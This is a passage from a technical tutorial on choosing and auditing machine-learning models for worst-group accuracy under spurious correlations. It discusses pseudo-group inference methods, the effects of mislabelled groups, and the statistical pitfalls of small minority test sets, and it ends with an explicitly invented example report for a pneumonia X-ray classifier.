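The shortfall is largest on CelebA, where worst-class accuracy also lost the most in Yang and colleagues' results. The Waterbirds result benefits from a validation set split equally between backgrounds within each class, which makes each class accuracy the plain average of its two group accuracies.

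The CheXpert experiment in the same paper shows why a developer might prefer worst-class accuracy even when group labels are available. The validation set has only 49 X-rays labelled "no finding", and race and gender divide them into six groups. The half used for selection has about 25 of these X-rays, or about four per group if the groups are equal in size. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 8 percentage points for the class and 20 for each group.

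BAM allows a more direct comparison between selecting by the gap in class accuracies and selecting with group labels. The method gives extra weight to the examples that a deliberately biased model misclassifies. In results compiled for the Evidential Alignment paper, BAM reached a WGA of 70.8% on MultiNLI when selected by the class accuracy gap and 71.2% when selected with group labels. On CivilComments it reached 79.3% both ways. The differences are smaller than the variation between runs. However, both are large text datasets, and neither resembles the balanced bird example.

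### Pseudo-group validation

When the classes are equally common and equally difficult, a developer needs some way to look inside them. A pseudo-group is a group that an algorithm infers, and pseudo-group validation uses such groups in place of the true ones:

1. Infer a value of the unknown spurious feature for every validation image.
2. Combine this value with the class label, which divides each class into pseudo-groups.
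3. Calculate each candidate model's accuracy in every pseudo-group.
4. Take the lowest of these accuracies as the candidate's selection score.

GramClust, a method from 2022, infers groups by clustering the images within each class. It describes each image by how strongly the features inside a network occur together, which captures texture and style more than the shape of the object. Waterbirds on land should end up in a different cluster from waterbirds on water because grass and waves have different textures. The user must also choose the number of clusters. With many clusters, each contains few images, and the lowest accuracy among them tends to be low by chance.

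Another approach infers the groups from the errors of a deliberately biased model. A model that classifies birds by their background misclassifies landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, so splitting each class into the images it gets right and the images it gets wrong recovers the groups. In the example of Models M and N, a biased model that used only the background would recover the groups exactly. Model M would then score 0% and Model N 92%.

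Later methods mostly differ in how they obtain the biased model or the split:

- **XRM** (2023) trains two networks on separate halves of the training data and pushes each to copy the other's confident mistakes, which strengthens their bias. It then groups images by whether a network that did not train on them gets them wrong.
- **uLA** (2023) starts from a network that has learned features without any class labels. It trains a simple classifier on those features and uses its predictions as the value of the spurious feature.
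- **EVaLS** (2024), the method in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, divides validation data into subsets on which an ordinary model behaves as differently as possible. It selects by the lowest accuracy over these subsets.

All of these methods depend on the biased model, or the clustering, picking up the spurious correlation that matters. If it picks up something else, such as image sharpness, the lowest pseudo-group accuracy measures performance on blurred images and may be unrelated to performance on waterbirds on land.

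Even when the algorithm finds the right feature, it will put some images in the wrong pseudo-group. Let *r* be the share of an inferred minority group that truly belongs to the minority. If the wrongly included majority images are typical of their group, a model's expected accuracy on the pseudo-group is

*r* × minority accuracy + (1 − *r*) × majority accuracy

The next table applies this to two models. One relies on the background and correctly classifies 30% of minority images and 99% of majority images. The other correctly classifies 90% of minority images and 95% of majority images.

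| Share of the inferred minority group that is correct | Background-reliant model | Better model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 90% | 60 points |
| 50% | 64.5% | 92.5% | 28 points |
| 20% | 85.2% | 94.0% | 8.8 points |

The order of the models stays the same, so a very large validation set would still lead to the right choice. But with ten images in the pseudo-group and an *r* of 20%, the difference between two such models is smaller than its standard error, which is about 13 points if their mistakes are independent.

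Inferring groups from a biased model's errors also favours candidates that make different mistakes from that model. The same happens when annotators search for minority images by checking a model's errors.

### How SpRAy infers groups

Delzer and Bender's study shows what wrong labels can do when the validation set is small. Delzer and Bender ran every correction method that needs group labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). SpRAy groups images by the parts of the image that the model relied on:

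1. An explanation method divides the model's output among the pixels. Starting from the last layer, it passes each neuron's share back to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions, until it reaches the image. The result is a map of how much each pixel contributed.
2. SpRAy compares the maps of all the images. Two maps at a distance *d* get a similarity of exp(−*d*² / 2*σ*²), where *σ* sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. In one common version, it counts as zero unless one map is among the other's nearest neighbours.
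3. From these similarities, SpRAy calculates a short list of numbers for each image that keeps similar maps close together, and clusters the images by these numbers.
4. A person inspects the clusters, decides which strategy each one represents, and labels whole clusters at once.

For portraits with a watermark, one cluster might contain maps that highlight the mouth, and another might contain maps that highlight the watermark. The maps can also come from a deeper layer of the network, where features that overlap in the image, such as texture and colour, may be easier to separate.

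Clustering is difficult on Delzer and Bender's data. In the symmetric datasets, each class has 500 training and validation images combined, and the clustering has to separate the ten minority-group images from the other 490. Complex spurious features make this even harder. A model can recognise gender from hair, beard, make-up or chin shape, so the maps for one gender may not look alike.

### What wrong labels did to selection

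In some of the minority groups that SpRAy inferred, as few as 20% of the images belonged there. A fairly accurate algorithm can produce such a group when the true minority is tiny. Suppose a class has 98 majority and 2 minority validation images. If the algorithm puts both minority images and 8 majority images in the minority group, it labels 92% of the class correctly, but only 2 of the 10 images in that group belong there.

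If this happens in both classes, each minority image changes AGA by 2.5 points instead of 12.5. A model that uses only the spurious feature gets 8 of 10 images right in each inferred minority group and every image right in the other two groups. Its validation AGA is 90%, although its true AGA is 50%. A second model gets both minority images in each class right and is equally accurate on the majority images in every pseudo-group. It ranks behind the first model once its accuracy on majority images falls below about 89%, even though its true AGA on the same images is still about 94% at that point.

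RR-ClArC, the method that penalises a network's sensitivity to the spurious feature, lost most of its benefit in two of Delzer and Bender's tests:

| Test AGA | Uncorrected | RR-ClArC, true labels | RR-ClArC, SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 68.7% | 57.0% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 79.8% | 68.8% |

On Follicles, the selected model was worse than the network before correction. Among the leading candidates, validation scores were no longer related to test scores, so a high validation AGA was no reason to expect a good model.

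RR-ClArC uses SpRAy's labels to find the direction of the spurious feature inside the network, and the search uses them again to calculate validation AGA. On CelebA Smiling, the top candidates trained with these labels included a better model than the one selected, so at least part of the loss came from selection. On Follicles, both uses may have contributed. Rescoring the same candidates with true validation labels would show how much of each loss came from selection alone.

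POTER's results suggest that learning can withstand contamination that would badly weaken a selection score. Its WGA was 87.9% with 10% of the reference set's class labels flipped, 85.7% with 20% and 82.5% with 30%. At 30%, about 60% of the images labelled "waterbird" were really landbirds, because landbirds are more common in that set. The experiment did not corrupt the group labels used for selection, so it did not test how well the search would cope with errors in them.

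When the validation set is this small, a person can correct many of the errors by hand. In the 200-image example above, the two inferred minority groups contain 20 images. Checking them takes minutes and would leave only the four true minority images in those groups. This would miss any minority images the algorithm had placed in a majority group, so the developer should also check a random sample of the majority groups, or all 200 images if the spurious feature is easy to see.

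### Detecting minority examples without a stopping point

Another way to depend less on group labels is to remove a setting that needs them. Just Train Twice has to stop its first model at the right epoch, because a network that trains long enough fits every training image and leaves no errors for the second model to learn from. Developers usually choose that epoch with group labels. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, proposes a signal that is available after training has finished.

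Kumar assumes that a network classifies majority images by a rule they share, such as "water means waterbird", but has to memorise details of individual minority images. Memorised predictions should change more easily when an image is altered, so Kumar blurs every training image and flags those whose predicted class changes. The flags and class labels together define four pseudo-groups. Kumar then retrains from the original starting weights, sampling equally from all four.

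| Group | Training images flagged | Test accuracy, ordinary training | Test accuracy, pseudo-groups | Test accuracy, true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 7.3% | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 70.7% | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Waterbirds on water | 3.5% | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% |

Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% with true group labels. The flagged images included 169 of the 240 minority images but also 293 majority images, so only 37% of the flagged images were minority images.

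The results for the two minority groups suggest that these false alarms do more harm than Kumar thinks. Kumar regards them as mostly harmless because giving extra weight to a majority image does less damage than overlooking a minority one. About half of the flagged waterbirds were on land, but only about a third of the flagged landbirds were on water. As a result, landbirds on water made up about 9% of the images drawn in retraining, compared with 25% under the true labels. Accuracy on this group rose by only 3.2 points, compared with 11.9 with true labels.

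The evidence is also limited to one dataset, one random seed and one blur setting, and Kumar did not compare the method with other ways of inferring groups under the same conditions. The choice of blur may matter a great deal. Blurring suits Waterbirds because it removes the details of a bird but preserves the colour of the background. If the spurious feature were a fine detail, such as a small hospital tag on an X-ray, blurring could remove it and change the predictions for majority images instead.

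The method still requires choosing the learning rate, the weight penalty and the length of retraining, and Kumar does not explain how to do this without group labels. The flags also don't translate directly into pseudo-groups for validation, because the argument depends on memorisation and the network has never trained on the validation images. The errors of a biased model are a more natural signal for those images.

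### POTER selected by average accuracy

POTER normally needs group labels for its reference set and for model selection, but a version tested on Waterbirds uses none. It uses the whole validation set as the reference and selects the settings and checkpoint by mean validation accuracy. Its worst-group accuracy on the test set was 89.3%, compared with 90.9% for the standard version.

That is a surprisingly small loss for a score that usually favours the shortcut. The loss is probably small because half of the Waterbirds validation images come from the minority groups, so relying on the shortcut greatly lowers average accuracy. POTER's developers also say that the balanced validation set probably helped, and that the validation data need to represent the test distribution.

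The search also had fewer bad configurations than many others. POTER's standard grid for Waterbirds has eight configurations, which combine two values for how sharply the weights vary with four limits on the largest weight.

Just Train Twice appears to contradict this result, since its WGA on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5% when Liu and colleagues tuned it for average accuracy on the same validation set. They may have weighted the groups by their shares of the training data, as is usual for average accuracy on Waterbirds. With those weights, the minority groups count for 5% of the score instead of 50%. Their search may also have included more poor configurations.

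With a validation set as skewed as the training data, average accuracy would again favour models that rely on the background. The reference set would also resemble the training set, so matching one to the other would do little to raise the weights POTER gives minority images. This version of POTER needs no group labels from the developer, but on Waterbirds it benefits from the group information that Sagawa and colleagues used to balance the backgrounds.

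## Checking a reported worst-group result

A paper or supplier that claims a high worst-group accuracy usually gives one number with a small error range. Whether to believe it depends on how the developers chose the model and how many minority examples they tested it on.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method is incomplete until its developers specify how to choose its settings. The paper studies models trained on data from several sources and tested on a new one, but the argument also applies to worst-group accuracy. Every selection rule relies on an assumption about how the test data resemble the available data. If two teams tune differently, readers may credit a method with a gain that came from the tuning. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned ordinary training carefully, it beat leading published results on four benchmarks by 0.8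 to 2.0 points, although on two of them they also used a larger network than most earlier work.

### How many examples of each group?

A reader needs the group counts for both validation and test. The validation counts indicate how far to trust the choice of model, and the test counts indicate how precise the final number is. The total size of a test set is a poor guide:

| Dataset | Test images | Smallest test group | Weight of one image | Standard error at 90% |
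|---|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanCars | 1,000 | about 125 | 0.8 points | 2.7 points |
| CelebA | 19,962 | 180 | 0.56 points | 2.2 points |
| SpuCoSun | 4,012 | about 250 | 0.4 points | 1.9 points |
| SpuCoAnimals | 4,000 | 500 | 0.2 points | 1.3 points |

On UrbanCars, Joshi and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 84.3% for PDE, which starts training on a small balanced subset and gradually adds the rest of the data, and 82.7% for plain group balancing. This 1.6-point difference amounts to two images in a group of 125.

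The reader also needs to know which group was the worst. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced SCER, which penalises a classifier for relying on feature differences between groups of the same class. They report a mean WGA of 91.4% on CelebA over three runs. The standard test set has 180 blond men, so if they had been the worst group in every run, the mean would be a whole number of correct classifications out of 540. But 493 correct gives 91.3% and 494 gives 91.5%, so on that test set at least one run must have had a different worst group. Accuracies for all the groups would show which one.

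### Which score, and how many candidates?

"We tuned on the validation set" does not identify the score used for selection. For example, the appendix of *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* says only that hyperparameters were chosen based on training convergence and performance on the validation data. The score, worst-class accuracy, appears elsewhere in the paper.

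*SpurCon* (2026), a study of medical images, describes its selection procedure in more detail. It tried 15 configurations of the weights in the training loss, all fixed in advance, and chose among them using a rank-based stability criterion on the validation set. A full account would also give the number of checkpoints per run.

The competing methods need an equally good search. Park and colleagues took many of their comparison results from earlier papers, including a WGA of 78.6% for Group DRO on Waterbirds. Joshi and colleagues reached 85.7% with Group DRO, and Sagawa and colleagues reached 90.5% with an adjustment for group size. SCER's 91.2% is therefore ahead of Group DRO by anything from 0.7 to 12.6 points, depending on whose result one uses. (Park and colleagues also compare SCER separately with a stronger, early-stopped version of Group DRO.)

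### Where did group labels enter?

"No group annotations" often means only that the training algorithm did not use them. The developers may still have used group labels to choose the hyperparameters and the stopping point. Park and colleagues are unusually open about this. They list eight methods, including ordinary training, as having no group labels in either training or validation, but they chose every method's checkpoint by worst-group accuracy and state that "all methods ultimately rely on group information for final model selection".

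The effect can be large. Yang and colleagues ran their benchmark both with and without group labels on the validation set. The methods below do not use group labels in training, so the labels could only affect selection:

| Test WGA | Waterbirds, selected without group labels | Waterbirds, selected with them | CelebA, selected without group labels | CelebA, selected with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
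| Ordinary training | 69.1% | 69.1% | 57.6% | 62.6% |
| Learning from Failure | 75.0% | 75.2% | 53.0% | 53.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 71.2% | 72.0% | 48.3% | 70.0% |

Just Train Twice gained almost 22 points on CelebA, though its result there had a standard deviation of 10.2 points across seeds. Selection therefore explains about two thirds of the CelebA gap between Yang and colleagues' result without group labels and the 81.1% that Liu and colleagues reached with the same method. Selection explains almost none of the corresponding gap on Waterbirds, so that gap must come from the search or the training.

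Kumar makes the stronger claim of "no group annotations at any stage", but leaves open how to choose the remaining settings without them.

The make-up of the validation set can also supply group information. Park and colleagues tested SCER on coloured digits with one group entirely absent from training. SCER reached a WGA of 59.6%, compared with 44.1% for Group DRO. They describe their validation data for coloured digits as balanced. If that also holds for this experiment, about 2,500 of the 10,000 validation images came from the missing group, and the result shows that SCER can cope without training examples of a group, but not that a developer could tune it without validation examples of that group.

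### Did the test set influence the choice?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call selection on test data an "oracle" method. They ask researchers to label such results clearly, avoid comparing them with results from methods tuned without test data, and limit access to the test data. In their own oracle experiments, they allowed 20 evaluations per algorithm and no early stopping.

Even a few evaluations on a small test group can produce a spurious gain. Suppose a developer tries ten equally good variants of a method on 180 minority test images and reports the best score. If each pair of variants disagrees on 5% of the images, that score will be about 1.8 percentage points too high on average.

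Papers are often unclear about which data was used to choose the hyperparameters. Park and colleagues write that they selected the hyperparameters with the highest worst-group accuracy, but they don't name the data in that sentence. The surrounding text suggests they used the validation set, though the published code would be a better source. For one experiment without group labels, they list 50,000 training images, 10,000 test images and no validation images, so readers should ask which data they used to choose the settings for that experiment.

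Some benchmarks now have explicit rules. The *submission guidelines* for MillionTrees, a benchmark on detecting trees in aerial images, require results on at least three random seeds and forbid using the test set for training or selection, even for entries that use outside data or specialised methods. These rules exclude the worst practices, but a result can satisfy both and still come from a model chosen using two minority validation images.

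### What did the developers repeat?

An error range describes only the variation between the repeated runs. Yang and colleagues' ranges cover three seeds of one chosen configuration, so they don't include variation from the hyperparameter search. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their whole study three times to check whether one method might beat another only because its random search was lucky. Each repetition used new hyperparameters, starting weights and data splits, and they trained 45,900 networks in total.

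| What is repeated | What stays the same | What the spread shows |
|---|---|---|
| Training with new seeds | Configuration, validation and test images | Luck in training |
| Selection on resampled validation images | Trained candidates, test images | Luck in the choice of model |
| Scoring on resampled test images | Trained models | Luck in the test sample |
| Search, training and data split | The collected data | All three together |

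### Auditing a gain of 1.5 points

Suppose a supplier claims that a new method raises worst-group accuracy by 1.5 points, from 89.6% to 91.1%. The worst group has 180 test images, and each method ran with three seeds. The new method classified 163, 164 and 165 images correctly, and the old one 161, 161 and 162. The standard deviation over seeds is 0.6 points for the new method and 0.3 for the old one.

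The gain looks convincing if we consider only the variation across seeds. The standard error of the difference between the two means is about 0.4 points, so the gain is about four standard errors.

All six models were tested on the same 180 images. A score near 90% has a standard error of about 2.2 points from the choice of images. If the two scores are treated as independent, their difference has a standard error of about 3.2 points, and a 95% interval for the 1.5-point gain runs from about −5 to +8 points. If the two methods were equally good, the new one would still lead by at least 1.5 points about 32% of the time.

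Running more seeds would hardly help. If two runs of the same method disagree on 5% of the images, averaging three runs lowers the standard error of the method's score from 2.2 to 2.0 points, and averaging a hundred lowers it only to 1.9. The remaining error comes from the choice of images. Some images are hard for every run, so a different set of 180 from the supplier might have raised or lowered all the runs' scores together.

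A per-image comparison gives a fairer test. Take the new method's run with 164 correct and an old run with 161. The strength of the evidence depends on how their disagreements divide:

| Only the new model right | Only the old model right | Standard error of the difference | Chance of a split at least this uneven if the models are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1.0 point | 25% |
| 6 | 3 | 1.7 points | 51% |
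| 12 | 9 | 2.5 points | 66% |

The comparison can reduce the standard error from 3.2 points to as little as 1.0, but even the most favourable split is weak evidence. To use all the seeds, the supplier could average each method's results on each image across its runs, then compare the averages image by image. If the methods disagree on 5% of images, reliably detecting a true gain of 1.5 points would take about 1,700 images from the group.

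The claim might still be true. A buyer with no other reason to prefer either method could reasonably pick the new one, but this evidence doesn't justify paying much more for it.

### Resampling the validation set

The audit so far takes the chosen configuration as given. To find out whether a slightly different validation set would have led to another choice, the developer can repeat the selection without training anything again:

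1. Save every candidate's prediction on every validation image.
2. From each group, draw as many images as the group contains, putting each image back after drawing it. Some images will appear several times and others not at all.
3. Apply the original selection rule to this new set, including its rule for ties, and record the winner.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each configuration wins.

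If several images come from one patient, the developer should draw whole patients instead of single images.

Suppose two configurations differ only on a minority group of 13 images. The first gets 11 right and the second gets 10, and they disagree on three images. The first is ahead in about 61% of resamples, they tie in 20%, and the second is ahead in 18%. The one-image lead is therefore a weak reason to choose the first. With dozens of candidates, the wins would usually be spread more widely.

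An unstable choice matters little if the frequent winners are all about equally good. After fixing the final choice, the developer should therefore also calculate and report the frequent winners' test WGA. If it ranges from 60% to 90%, the method's good result depended heavily on luck.

A stable result is less informative when the group is tiny. Suppose a group has two images, and a model that relies on the background happens to classify both correctly. Every resample of the group contains only copies of those two images, so the model always scores 100% on it and the choice looks stable.

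Resampling also can't show that the whole validation set is unrepresentative. In *SpurBreast*, Won et al. (2025) set aside 150 randomly chosen patients from a breast MRI dataset for testing, then built training and validation sets in which a feature such as ethnicity was correlated with the presence of a tumour. A model that relies on such a feature can score well in validation and much worse on the test patients. Nearly every resample of that validation set would contain the same correlation, so a model that relies on it could keep scoring best. Only data from elsewhere, such as another hospital, can reveal the problem.

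### A specimen report

The following invented report continues the 1.5-point example. The classifier detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, and the spurious feature is scanner type, because most pneumonia patients in the data were X-rayed on a portable scanner.

| Group | Validation X-rays | Test X-rays | Test accuracy, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, portable scanner | 600 | 2,000 | 95.5% |
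| Pneumonia, fixed scanner | 40 | 180 | **91.1%** |
| Healthy, portable scanner | 60 | 220 | 93.2% |
| Healthy, fixed scanner | 900 | 3,000 | 96.0% |

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model reported | The new method's middle run of three |
| Selection score | AGA on the validation set, with ties broken by average group loss |
| Search | 16 configurations with 20 checkpoints each, or 320 candidates, for both the new and the old method |
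| Group labels | None in training. All 1,600 validation X-rays, for selection. All test X-rays, for evaluation |
| Use of the test set | None until both models were final |
| WGA | New: 164 of 180, or 91.1% (95% Wilson interval 86.0% to 94.5%). Old: 161 of 180, or 89.4% (84.1% to 93.1%) |
| Per-image comparison | Only the new model right on 6 X-rays, only the old model right on 3. Difference 1.7 points (95% interval −1.6 to 4.9) |
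| Three training seeds | New: mean 91.1%, standard deviation 0.6 points. Old: mean 89.6%, standard deviation 0.3 points |
| Resampled selection | The chosen configuration won 38% of 1,000 resamples. The test WGA of the other frequent winners ranged from 88.9% to 91.7% |
| Whole search repeated on two new splits | Differences in WGA of −0.6 and +2.2 points |
| Source of the minority X-rays | One per patient, all from two hospitals. No evidence for other hospitals |
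| Claim | Both methods reach a WGA of about 90%. The data do not establish which is better |
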